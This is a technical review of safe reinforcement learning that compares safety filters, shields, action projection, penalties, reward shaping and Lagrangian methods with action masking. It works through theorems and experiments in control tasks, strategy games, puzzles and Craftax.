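*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that blocking actions need not lower the final return. Its main theorem concerns a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. This filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The agent can then take exactly the actions available to any agent that never breaks the rules, so the best return a rule-abiding agent can achieve is the same with or without the filter. A stricter filter also blocks some safe actions, which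 the best policy may need.

The theorem compares the agent with the best driver who never collides, who may well be slower than the best driver overall. It is therefore compatible with Krasowski and colleagues' remark that safety and performance often conflict, since a faster car arrives earlier but has more trouble avoiding collisions. The theorem also describes only what the agent eventually learns, not how long learning takes.

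Perfect filters are hard to build because the standard exact computation doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. The simulated car in the study has more than 40 observation variables, so the researchers trained approximate filters, one of which let some violations through.

When every action carries some risk, a classical shield may block almost all of them, because it blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. A designer might prefer to limit the overall probability of harm, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it.

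Their proof uses a small example that can be restated with corridors. A robot enters the left or the right corridor with equal chance. Each corridor has a safe exit and an exit that always ends in a crash, and the designer accepts a crash probability of up to 50%. A policy that uses the dangerous exit in only one corridor meets this limit. If the shield permits both dangerous exits, it also permits a policy that uses both and always crashes, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. The shield observes only the corridor the robot is in, while whether the policy meets the limit also depends on what the robot would have done in the other one.

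A common shortcut is to block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a chosen factor. Heck and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee any limit on total risk, because several acceptable risks in a row can add up to more than the limit. Their shields keep the guarantee by permitting just some of the policies that meet the limit, for example by closing only the right-hand dangerous exit. These shields can allow much more than a classical one, but building them may take a large record of past situations and choices.

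### Action aliasing

Projection can make learning harder even if the filter is perfect. If the taxi may drive at up to 50, proposed speeds of 55, 63 and 90 all become 50, so they lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing. If the best speed is 40 and the agent proposes 63, the reward does not indicate that a lower proposal would be better.

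The agent loses information only in the direction in which the projection moves its action. If the taxi also chooses a steering angle, it can still learn to steer while the speeds it proposes stay above the limit. When several limits apply at once, the agent loses information in more directions. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection also places the agent at the edge of what is permitted. This often leaves few permitted actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none.

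Replacing forbidden actions with a fixed fallback also maps many proposals to one action. Masking a list of actions avoids this because the agent's chosen action is always carried out. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues mask by scaling the full range down to the permitted one. If the full range is 0 to 100 and the permitted range is 25 to 75, a proposal of 60 becomes 55 and one of 80 becomes 65, so different proposals still produce different actions. However, their method requires both ranges to have the same centre, which may exclude some safe actions.

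Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put a projection filter. One is in the environment, where the filter leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and the agent trains on its own proposals. Many algorithms have a critic, a network that estimates the return of an action, and the agent improves by changing its actions in the direction that raises this estimate. Because proposals of 55, 63 and 90 all earn the same return, an accurate critic gives the same estimate for every proposal above 50, and the agent can't tell from it which direction to move.

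A filter in the policy is the last layer of the agent's own network, so the critic evaluates only permitted actions and the training signal must pass back through the projection. The projection maps both 63 and 64 to 50, so its derivative there is zero and the signal disappears. This always happens with a filter in the policy, whereas with a filter in the environment, a slightly inaccurate critic may still have enough slope for the agent to keep learning.

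In principle, the two placements have the same best possible return. They also produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which samples its actions and has a critic that rates states instead of actions. In the experiments, A2C's average return on a pendulum task was −177.09 with either placement.

The results differed for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state. Markgraf and colleagues tested it on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They also tried several remedies for aliasing. With the filter in the environment, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

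penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

When the filter was part of the policy, they either added the same term to the training objective or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. The added term can only move proposed actions to the edge of the permitted range, while the penalty critic can also move them inside it. The table gives average returns, and values closer to zero are better.

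| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, added term | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The filter in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks without a remedy, partly because several training runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment on every task. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, since the table shows the best of four values of w for each. Placing the filter in the policy took about 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so Markgraf and colleagues consider the plain filter in the environment a strong starting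 point.

The penalty's effect on the environment filter varied widely across tasks. On the quadrotor task, the plain filter corrected an average of 194 actions per episode, and a penalty with w = 2 reduced this to 46 while improving the return. On the obstacle task, where the best safe route runs close to the obstacles, the same weight increased corrections from 84 to 97 and worsened the return from −34.2 to −48.1. On the energy task, w = 1 eliminated corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

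## Theory: what penalties and reward shaping can and cannot do

A filter removes a forbidden action, while a penalty leaves it available but reduces the agent's reward for taking it. An agent trained with penalties will follow a rule only if breaking it doesn't increase its expected return. That depends on more than the size of the penalty, because some breaches go undetected and some penalties arrive late.

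### The smallest penalty that works

Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns a return of 8 and the lawful route earns 5. If the agent loses p points each time it takes the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 8 − p, so the lawful route is better only if p exceeds 3. An agent that maximises its return therefore changes its behaviour abruptly, taking the shortcut every time at a penalty of 2.9 and never at 3.1.

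If a sensor catches only one breach in ten, the average loss is p ÷ 10, so the penalty must exceed 30 to make the lawful route better on average. But the agent learns from single episodes, and in nine out of ten breaches the shortcut still earns 8. The chance that its first ten breaches all go unpunished is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If the agent can't avoid breaches altogether, a very large penalty can make it abandon the task. Suppose the environment imposes a penalty p for every breach, and the lawful route ends in an accidental breach 5% of the time. That route is then worth 5 − 0.05p, and staying put is worth 0. When p is above 100, the best policy is to stay put, and the violation rate drops to zero because the agent no longer does the task.

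Delay also raises the threshold. A car that is going too fast to stop keeps collecting reward until it hits something. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate the penalty for such cases in a deterministic environment. They assume that an accident follows within H steps once it has become unavoidable, and that the agent then loses C on every later step. An agent that makes the fatal choice earns at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, on every step. Comparing the two discounted totals gives

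C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of 10 steps, C must exceed 0.11 if γ is 0.99 and 1.87 if γ is 0.9. With a delay of 50 steps, the two thresholds are 0.65 and 193.

Their algorithm applies this formula to the rewards observed so far and looks ten steps ahead in a learned model. The proof for learned models requires the agent to assume the worst outcome possible under the model. In the experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the model's predictions instead because this worked better, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

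### When a finite penalty gives exact compliance

A penalty is exact if every optimal policy for the penalised problem also solves the original problem with its hard rule. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that any penalty for entering a failure state is exact if it is above some finite threshold. With such a penalty, the optimal agent earns as much reward as it can without ever failing.

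The proof requires a deterministic environment and a rule that allows no risk. Once failure becomes unavoidable, it must happen within a fixed time. The agent must also start in a state from which it can avoid failure, and it must find an optimal policy.

In one of their examples, a robot loses 1 point per second on a shelf unless it waits at the far end, gains 1 point per second while falling, and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. For the shelf and discounting in their main plots, and taking their unit of time as a second, the threshold is about 1.99 × eᵀ − 1, where T is the length of the fall. The penalty must exceed 4.4 for a one-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the first bad state when one leads to another.

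The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In one simulation, a satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for settling at the right distance, any positive penalty was enough. When it was rewarded for being near that distance at any speed, the threshold rose to 111, since the satellite could collect the reward on its way to a failure. Deducting reward for high speed and thruster use instead gave a threshold of 136.

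A penalty can guarantee compliance only if some policy can comply. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason within a cost limit, proves that the optimal policy meets the limit with probability 1 as the penalty grows without bound, if some policy can meet the limit with a finite expected return. If no policy can, every policy incurs the unbounded penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

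When a rule can be broken by varying amounts, the shape of the penalty affects whether it stops violations completely. Suppose a taxi gains 3 points for each unit by which it exceeds the speed limit. A penalty of p points per unit stops the speeding completely once p is above 3. A penalty of px², where x is the excess speed, never does, because the net gain, 3x − px², is largest at x = 3/(2p), which is above zero for every finite p. *CSPO* reports that, more generally, smooth penalties enforce a limit exactly only as their weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit do so at a finite weight.

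A rule that tolerates some risk is harder to enforce with a penalty. Suppose the designer allows the shortcut in up to 10% of episodes. The best compliant agent takes it in exactly 10%. But the agent that is optimal under the penalty always takes it if the penalty is below 3 and never does if the penalty is above 3. At exactly 3, both routes are worth the same, so every frequency from 0 to 100% is optimal. Massiani and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a penalty alone may not single out the policy the designer wants.

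Their theory also treats the value of each state separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all states. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough for a network.

### Agents that keep some randomness

Many algorithms reward the agent for keeping its choices varied, a technique called entropy regularisation. The optimal policy is then a softmax over the action values divided by a temperature α, so every action has a nonzero probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty is exact in this setting. It also proves that a large enough penalty can push the probability of each action that makes failure unavoidable below any chosen level δ.

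For a single choice between the shortcut and the lawful route, the formula is

probability of the shortcut = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((p − 3) ÷ α))

At a temperature of 1, the penalty must be 7.6 to reduce the risk of breaking a rule to 1% per choice, and 9.9 to reduce it to 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, reducing it to 1% requires a penalty of 12.2. Even a 1% risk per choice adds up over a long episode.

But the lawful route becomes the more likely choice once the penalty exceeds 3. An agent that explores during training but always takes its most likely action afterwards can therefore be safe at a much lower penalty. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove more generally that, above a finite penalty threshold, the most likely action is safe in every state from which the agent can avoid failure.

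On a small grid with a cliff, a sufficiently high temperature overcame any fixed penalty, so designers have to raise the temperature and the penalty together. In some cases, high temperatures also led a simulated hopping robot to learn to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress, but these can change what the agent learns to do. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles. It received a bonus for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so each lap earned more reward.

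Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

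The potential of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Without discounting, a lap on the bicycle would earn no shaping reward, because the agent would lose as much riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

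The same cancellation stops potential-based shaping from enforcing a rule. Suppose the designer gives the state just after the shortcut a potential of −100 and all other states a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent loses 100 points when it enters that state and gets them back when it leaves, so the shortcut is still worth 8 and the lawful route 5. An ordinary penalty works because the agent never gets the points back. A designer could keep the loss by leaving the potential at −100 when the episode ends, but this breaks the condition that keeps shaping from changing the optimal policy, and the shaping then acts as an ordinary penalty.

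Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other form of added reward can make the optimal policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, later work extended the method to potentials that change over time and proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions.

Shaping can still affect how many violations occur during training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that adding the potentials to an agent's initial value estimates produces the same updates as shaping. In the shortcut example, the agent in effect starts with a very low estimate of the state beyond the shortcut. After one try, it will avoid the shortcut for a while. If it keeps exploring, it will eventually learn that the shortcut yields more reward, and the violations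 will return.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method finds the size of the penalty automatically. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the underlying problem in its standard form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of: expected return − λ × (expected cost − budget)

For a fixed weight λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty. The weight update described earlier solves the outer problem in small steps, changing λ each time by the step size times the difference between the average cost and the budget.

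In the shortcut example, suppose each use of the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Assume the agent learns the best policy for the current weight before each update.

| Rounds | Weight λ | Agent's choice | Change in λ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0 to 2.70 | Always the shortcut | +0.45 |
| 8–11 | 3.15 to 3.00 | Always the lawful route | −0.05 |
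| 12 | 2.95 | Always the shortcut | +0.45 |
| 13–21 | 3.40 to 3.00 | Always the lawful route | −0.05 |
| 22 | 2.95 | Always the shortcut | +0.45 |

The agent breaks the rule throughout the first seven rounds because the weight is still too low. It then repeats a cycle of one round with the shortcut and nine without. Its shortcut rate averages exactly 10% over each cycle, as the budget requires, but the policy in any single round takes the shortcut either always or never. A designer who stops training after round 22 gets an agent that always takes it.

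A real agent also needs time to respond to a new weight, which lengthens the delay. *CSPO* calls this dual lag and adds an immediate correction only when the cost exceeds the budget. The correction is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost, which reduces overshooting. It doesn't change the set of possible solutions, so the agent's final target is the same.

Even a Lagrangian agent that has converged can have very bad episodes. The objective penalizes only the expected cost, so if a policy with rare disasters has the same average cost as a steadier one and a slightly higher return, training will favor it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a plain Lagrangian agent to drive a simulated car. Its average cost was 19.2, under the limit of 25, but 29.2% of its episodes exceeded the limit. Those episodes had an average cost of 48.1, so the rest must have averaged about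 7.

They instead constrain only the part of each episode's cost that exceeds the budget, so episodes under budget no longer offset those over it. The agent must also track how much of its budget it has used, because the same risk may be acceptable early in an episode but not after several collisions. With this change and random starting budgets in training, 9.4% of episodes exceeded the limit, and the return fell from 36.7 to 33.3.

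*FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters, describes another drawback of penalties and Lagrangian weights. They put reward and safety in the same training objective, so an update that improves one can worsen the other.

### Valid action suppression

All of this assumes that the agent can learn separately where an action is good and where it is bad. A taxi agent cannot legally drop anyone off until it has made its first pick-up, so it learns early on that drop-offs never earn a reward. It may then rarely try one when it reaches the destination with a passenger. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect, in which training an agent to avoid an action where it is forbidden also makes the agent less likely to take it where it is needed.

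They assume that the network represents each state s as a list of numerical features φ(s) and scores each action a by a weighted sum of those features. The weights for a are the same in every state, so when training lowers them because a was a bad choice in one state, the score of a also falls in any state with similar features.

Their theorem concerns an action a and a state s* that the agent has not yet visited and where a is permitted. It has two conditions:

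1. In every visited state, a is forbidden and worth less than the best permitted action by some margin.
2. The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where E is the average over visited states, and c(s) is the probability of a in state s times the amount by which a is worse than the agent's average action there.

At each training step, the score of a in s* then falls by

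κ = η × φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate. Let K_T be the sum of these reductions over T steps. If all n actions start out equally likely, then

probability of a in s* after T steps ≤ exp(−K_T) ÷ n

In the proof, each update raises some scores and lowers others by the same total, so the changes in s* add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax's denominator is then at least n times the geometric mean of its starting terms. The numerator shrinks by a factor of exp(−K_T), which gives the bound. For the taxi's six actions, lowering the drop-off's score by a total of 5 reduces its probability from one in six to at most about one in 890.

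The bound is exponential in K_T, but not necessarily in the number of training steps. Zabounidis and colleagues describe suppression as exponential in training steps, but their formula for κ includes the probability of a in the visited states, so each update suppresses the action less as it becomes rarer there. If all states had identical features, K_T would grow no faster than the logarithm of T, and the bound would fall no faster than roughly 1/T. That can still be enough to stop an agent from finding the one place where it needs the action, and Zabounidis and colleagues did measure a steep fall in the survival game Craftax.

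In theory, entropy regularisation limits the damage. With an entropy weight β, maximum reward r_max and discount factor γ, an action's probability provably can't fall below exp(−r_max ÷ (β(1 − γ))). But when r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, this floor is exp(−10,000), which is too small to offer practical protection. A much larger β would raise the floor but make the agent act more randomly everywhere.

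Suppression does not require an explicit penalty. In Craftax, an invalid action earns nothing and wastes a turn, which already makes it worse than a useful action. A penalty makes the forbidden action even worse, which increases c(s) and the size of each push. Under the exact-penalty theorem, the optimal policy remains optimal as the penalty grows, but the suppression theorem suggests that a larger penalty can make that policy harder to reach. A mask avoids this problem because forbidden actions have no effect on the update.

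The theorem applies to fixed features, but a real network's features change during training, and the network may learn to distinguish the two kinds of state. The theorem also covers only the period before the agent first visits s*. Once the agent has tried the action there and received the reward, training can raise the action's probability again.

### The case for penalties

A penalty requires much less knowledge than a filter. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, the engineer lists only the accidents to avoid, and the agent learns from experience which earlier states make them unavoidable. *Viability of Future Actions* similarly argues that a designer without a model of the system usually doesn't know which actions keep it safe in the long run, but can still add a penalty and use a standard learning algorithm.

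Penalties also suit limits that a designer is willing to trade against performance, because a penalty lets the agent accept a small breach for a large gain, whereas a filter can only permit or block an action. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent that takes the limit as an input, so an operator can change it after training and see how much extra return a looser limit would bring.

The policy may also learn the rule. An agent trained without a mask has to learn when each action is useful, and in experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, such agents needed no mask after training.

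Some rules only make sense if the agent can break others. A taxi might have a duty not to stop on a pedestrian crossing, and another to clear the crossing at once if it does. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a thesis on teaching agents social and legal norms, handles such cases with penalties. The method writes each violation as a formula about events over time and subtracts points whenever the formula becomes true. It can also represent conflicting norms and permissions that act as exceptions.

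The penalties are again hard to choose. If the penalty for stopping on the crossing is 4 points and the agent can stop there ten times in an episode, the penalty for breaking a more important rule must be more than 40, or the agent may break that rule to avoid ten lesser breaches. Tulcan's first version set the penalties by trial and error. The second computes them from a ranking of the norms, with a formal guarantee that the agent follows the norms as far as possible. Since no list of norms covers every situation, a third version permits a violation when the values behind the norms justify it.

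## Experiments in games and puzzles: masks against penalties

Games are a good place to compare masks with penalties because the program that runs a game already determines which actions are legal. Researchers can train one agent with an oracle mask and another with a penalty, keep everything else the same, and count the invalid attempts. In most of these experiments, masked agents learn faster. Agents without a mask lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their reward.

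### Harvesting in a small strategy game

Huang and Ontañón ran their comparison in 2020 on μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent controls a base and a worker that mines resources. It earns 1 point when the worker picks up a resource and another when the worker delivers it to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

An action in this game has eight parts, including which unit to command, what it should do and which unit to attack. The agent picks a unit by naming a map square, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can command. A randomly chosen square therefore holds such a unit one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. Counting all eight parts, the number of possible actions grows from 2.4 million on the smaller map to 3.1 billion on the larger one.

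Huang and Ontañón trained agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four seeds per setting. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. Some agents had a mask on two of the eight parts of each action, the unit to command and the unit to attack, which ruled out invalid unit choices. The others had no mask and received 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action. The table gives the average reward over the last ten episodes, with the average number of invalid unit choices per episode in parentheses.

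| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty −0.01 | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.25 (5.1) | 40 (0.02) | 30 (0.02) | 0 (0) |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.25 (193.1) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 (187.2) | 1 (0.02) | 0.75 (0) | 0.25 (0) |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 (198.6) | 0.5 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0 (49.7) |

Masked agents earned 40 points on every map. On the three larger maps, no group of unmasked agents averaged more than 1 point per episode, the equivalent of a single pick-up.

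The penalties did teach the rule. Agents without a penalty chose an invalid unit at nearly every step on the larger maps, while a penalty brought the number down to practically zero in eight of nine settings. The exception was the penalty of −1 on the largest map, where the average of 49.7 would fit one seed that chose an invalid unit at almost every step and three that never did. In the other eight settings, the training would look successful if judged only by the violation rate, but the agents hardly harvested anything.

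The size of the rewards may explain how this happens. A new agent on the 24×24 map makes about 199 invalid choices per episode, so it loses about 2 points at a penalty of 0.01 and 199 points at a penalty of 1. A pick-up earns 1 point. The quickest way to improve is to avoid penalties altogether, which the agent can do by selecting the base or the worker and doing nothing. Huang and Ontañón also think that a penalty of 1 discourages exploration. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents without a penalty failed too, and almost never managed to give the worker an order.

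According to Huang and Ontañón, penalised agents sometimes struggled to find their first reward. On the 10×10 map, masked agents found it after 0.05% of the training, or 250 steps, while agents with a penalty of −1 took 3.43%, or about 17,000 steps. (The paper's text gives 3.43% for a penalty of −0.01, but its results table lists 1.57% for that penalty.) Even the slowest group still had more than 96% of the training left after its first reward, so the agents' bigger problem seems to have been repeating the success.

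The experiment's three error counts cover only the choice of unit, so they leave out other mistakes that masked agents could still make, such as sending the worker into a wall.

### More training and fuller masks

Training for more than half a million steps closes some of the gap. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the harvesting task with a million steps. Agents trained with a penalty of −0.01 earned more than 30 points on the 10×10 map, compared with 0.5 in the earlier study, but this penalty still hardly worked on the two largest maps. A penalty of −0.1 again led to fewer invalid actions and less reward.

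The standard mask did worse than it had in 2020. Masked agents first reached 40 points after only 3% to 7% of training, but their results then became unstable and averaged about 34. On the 4×4 map, agents with the small penalty beat the masked agents. Zabounidis and colleagues cite this study to claim that masks outperform penalties by more than 50%. That claim is plausible for the larger maps but wrong for the smallest one.

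Two other ways of training with a mask came close to 40 points in the same experiments. One, naive masking, leaves the mask out of the update. Huang and Ontañón had also found that it scored well but inconsistently. Their naively masked agents averaged 59.6 points on the 4×4 map, where they learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. On the 24×24 map, they needed 49% of the training to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for properly masked agents.

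The averages for penalties hide an all-or-nothing pattern. *Drhou's workspace*, the public log of the runs by Hou and colleagues, lists the final reward of each seed on the 4×4 map:

| Penalty | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| −0.1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

With the larger penalty, three agents learned the task perfectly and one learned nothing. Huang and Ontañón's average of exactly 30 for the same setting is consistent with this split. A penalty that is somewhat too large may therefore increase the risk that training fails completely, without affecting the other runs. Four seeds are too few to estimate that risk.

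How much a mask helps also depends on which choices it covers. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 300 million steps on the full game, which also involves building and fighting. Masking only the type of action, such as "move" or "attack", made little difference, but masking every part of the action improved the results considerably. A mask that covers only the type lets the agent send a worker in any of four directions, even if three are blocked. The researchers suspect that this is why an earlier study of StarCraft II, where the mask covers only action types, found a smaller benefit. Their evidence is limited because they compared only the best of four seeds for each design and tested no penalties.

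### Puzzles in which the agent learns its mask

All of these masks come from the game's own code. If an agent sees only a picture of the board, a program can't check which moves are legal until the picture is converted into facts about the board. Han and colleagues developed neuro-symbolic action masking (NSAM) for this situation. The designer writes down the rules, and the system learns to read the board.

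In their Sudoku, the agent fills a grid so that no number appears twice in a row or column. The designer supplies two kinds of rule. Constraints say which boards are possible; for instance, a cell cannot hold both a 1 and a 2. Preconditions say when a move is allowed, so a 1 may go into a cell only if its row and column don't contain a 1 yet. NSAM then works as follows:

1. Before training, software compiles the constraints into a logical circuit, which gives a probability of zero to every impossible description of the board.
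2. At each move, a neural network takes in the picture and sets the circuit's remaining probabilities. The circuit then returns the most likely description of the board.
3. The software checks the precondition of every move against this description and masks the moves that fail.
4. After the move, an automatic check or a human label records whether the boards before and after it obey the constraints.
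5. Every 1,000 steps, the network trains on these records. For each past move, the circuit adds up the probabilities of all descriptions in which the move's precondition holds. Training pushes this sum towards 1 if the move was fine and towards 0 if it broke a constraint.

The network never receives the correct description of a board, so it has to learn to recognize the digits from which moves broke the rules. Until it can, the mask makes mistakes, and NSAM agents do break rules, mostly early in training. The circuit's size can also grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints. A 5×5 board has 125 facts (25 cells with five possible numbers each) and 782 constraint clauses. The software only has to build the circuit once, and each later query takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

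Han and colleagues tested NSAM with five seeds on 16 tasks. The tasks involved Sudoku, Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and colouring a network so that neighbouring nodes differ. They compared NSAM with plain PPO, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the self-adjusting penalty weight, and with two methods that use knowledge of the rules, PLPG and KCAC. PLPG learns a soft mask, which makes actions less likely without ruling them out. KCAC uses the same type of circuit as NSAM but was designed for actions that combine several choices.

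The table shows the share of training episodes with at least one forbidden move, with the final reward in parentheses.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | KCAC | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku 2×2 | 14.9% (1.3) | 0.7% (1.3) | 9.2% (1.3) | 5.9% (−0.8) | 0.1% (1.3) |
| Sudoku 3×3 | 99.6% (−0.4) | 99.9% (−0.4) | 57.1% (1.5) | 8.9% (−0.9) | 0.3% (1.6) |
| Sudoku 5×5 | 100% (−5.2) | 100% (−5.3) | 94.9% (−0.5) | 18.3% (−3.3) | 4.3% (2.7) |
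| 8 queens | 100% (−0.1) | 100% (−0.3) | 100% (−0.2) | 41.6% (1.0) | 1.1% (1.0) |
| 10 queens | 100% (−0.6) | 100% (−1.0) | 100% (−0.8) | 98.2% (−1.6) | 1.5% (1.0) |
| Picture Sudoku 5×5 | 100% (−2.2) | 100% (−2.5) | 88.5% (−2.9) | 53.7% (−1.4) | 2.5% (0.8) |

NSAM had the lowest violation rate on all 16 tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1%, and no other method earned a higher reward on any of them. On the smallest Sudoku, the Lagrangian method cut PPO's violation rate from 14.9% to 0.7% without lowering the reward. That board has only four cells and eight possible moves, so an agent can learn about each move by trying it. On the smallest picture Sudoku, the method cut the rate from 60% to 25%. On the other 14 tasks, at least 99.9% of the Lagrangian method's training episodes contained a forbidden move.

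A single forbidden move is enough for an episode to count as a violation, so a rate of 100% doesn't show how often an agent makes mistakes. An agent that got one move in five wrong, independently each time, would break a rule in 99.6% of 25-move episodes, and one that got half its moves wrong would have almost the same rate. PPO-Lagrangian may therefore have reduced the number of forbidden moves on the larger boards without any effect on this measure. Low rates are more informative, because an agent can stay at 4.3% over 25 moves only if it makes a mistake on no more than about one move in 570.

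The methods also started with unequal information. NSAM was given the preconditions of every move. The cost-based methods had only a signal that added 1 to the cost after a forbidden move, derived from the same records that NSAM trains on. To show the effect of this difference, Han and colleagues trained NSAM and PPO-Lagrangian on a single forbidden move. PPO-Lagrangian made that one move less likely, while NSAM made four moves less likely, because the rules imply that the others are forbidden for the same reason. Much of NSAM's lead over PPO-Lagrangian may therefore come from having the rules, and the experiment can't separate this from the advantage of a mask over a penalty. The paper also gives no cost budget for the Lagrangian agents, and a budget above zero would have allowed them some violations.

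But knowledge of the constraints was not enough by itself. KCAC also had this knowledge and still broke a rule in 94.9% of episodes on the 5×5 Sudoku, though it was not designed for this kind of problem. When Han and colleagues replaced NSAM's circuit with an ordinary neural network, learning became highly unstable.

The experiments don't include an agent with an oracle mask, which would have been a useful comparison. For the versions without pictures, a few lines of code could compute such a mask, and it would have allowed no violations. NSAM is worth its complexity only when nobody can write such code.

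### A billion steps in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents for much longer, a billion steps, in Craftax. In this survival game, the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through nine floors. Typically, only 5 to 8 of the 43 actions are valid at any moment. Craftax has no penalty for invalid actions, so the experiment compares agents trained with and without a mask.

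Early in training, unmasked agents chose a valid action on fewer than 15% of steps, but choosing at random would give between 12% and 19%. The action for going down a staircase is better evidence of harm. In states where it was valid, its probability fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000 within 50 million steps, in line with the theorem on valid action suppression. It then stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million steps, until the agents had reached staircases often enough to relearn the action. With a mask, the probability in those states was roughly 50% to 100%.

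This disadvantage had mostly disappeared by the end of training. The table shows average returns over four seeds for three kinds of network. The simplest has no memory, the recurrent one carries information from step to step, and the hybrid combines two more powerful kinds of memory. Craftax-Classic is a smaller version of the game, with 17 actions and one floor.

| Network | Craftax, no mask | Craftax, mask | Classic, no mask | Classic, mask |
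|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.9 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

Masking improved the simplest network's performance in Craftax by 13%, but that of the other two by only about 4%. The hybrid network's gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.3 among its masked runs, and in Craftax-Classic the unmasked agents did slightly better. Zabounidis and colleagues write that recovery from suppression takes most of the training budget in environments with rare rewards. In Craftax, the staircase action stayed below 1 in 100 for a little over a tenth of the training, which left the unmasked agents plenty of time to catch up.

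Even this small advantage may come only partly from blocking invalid actions. The mask also forbids walking into lava, which is a valid but fatal move in Craftax, so the masked agents didn't have to learn to avoid it by dying, as the others did.

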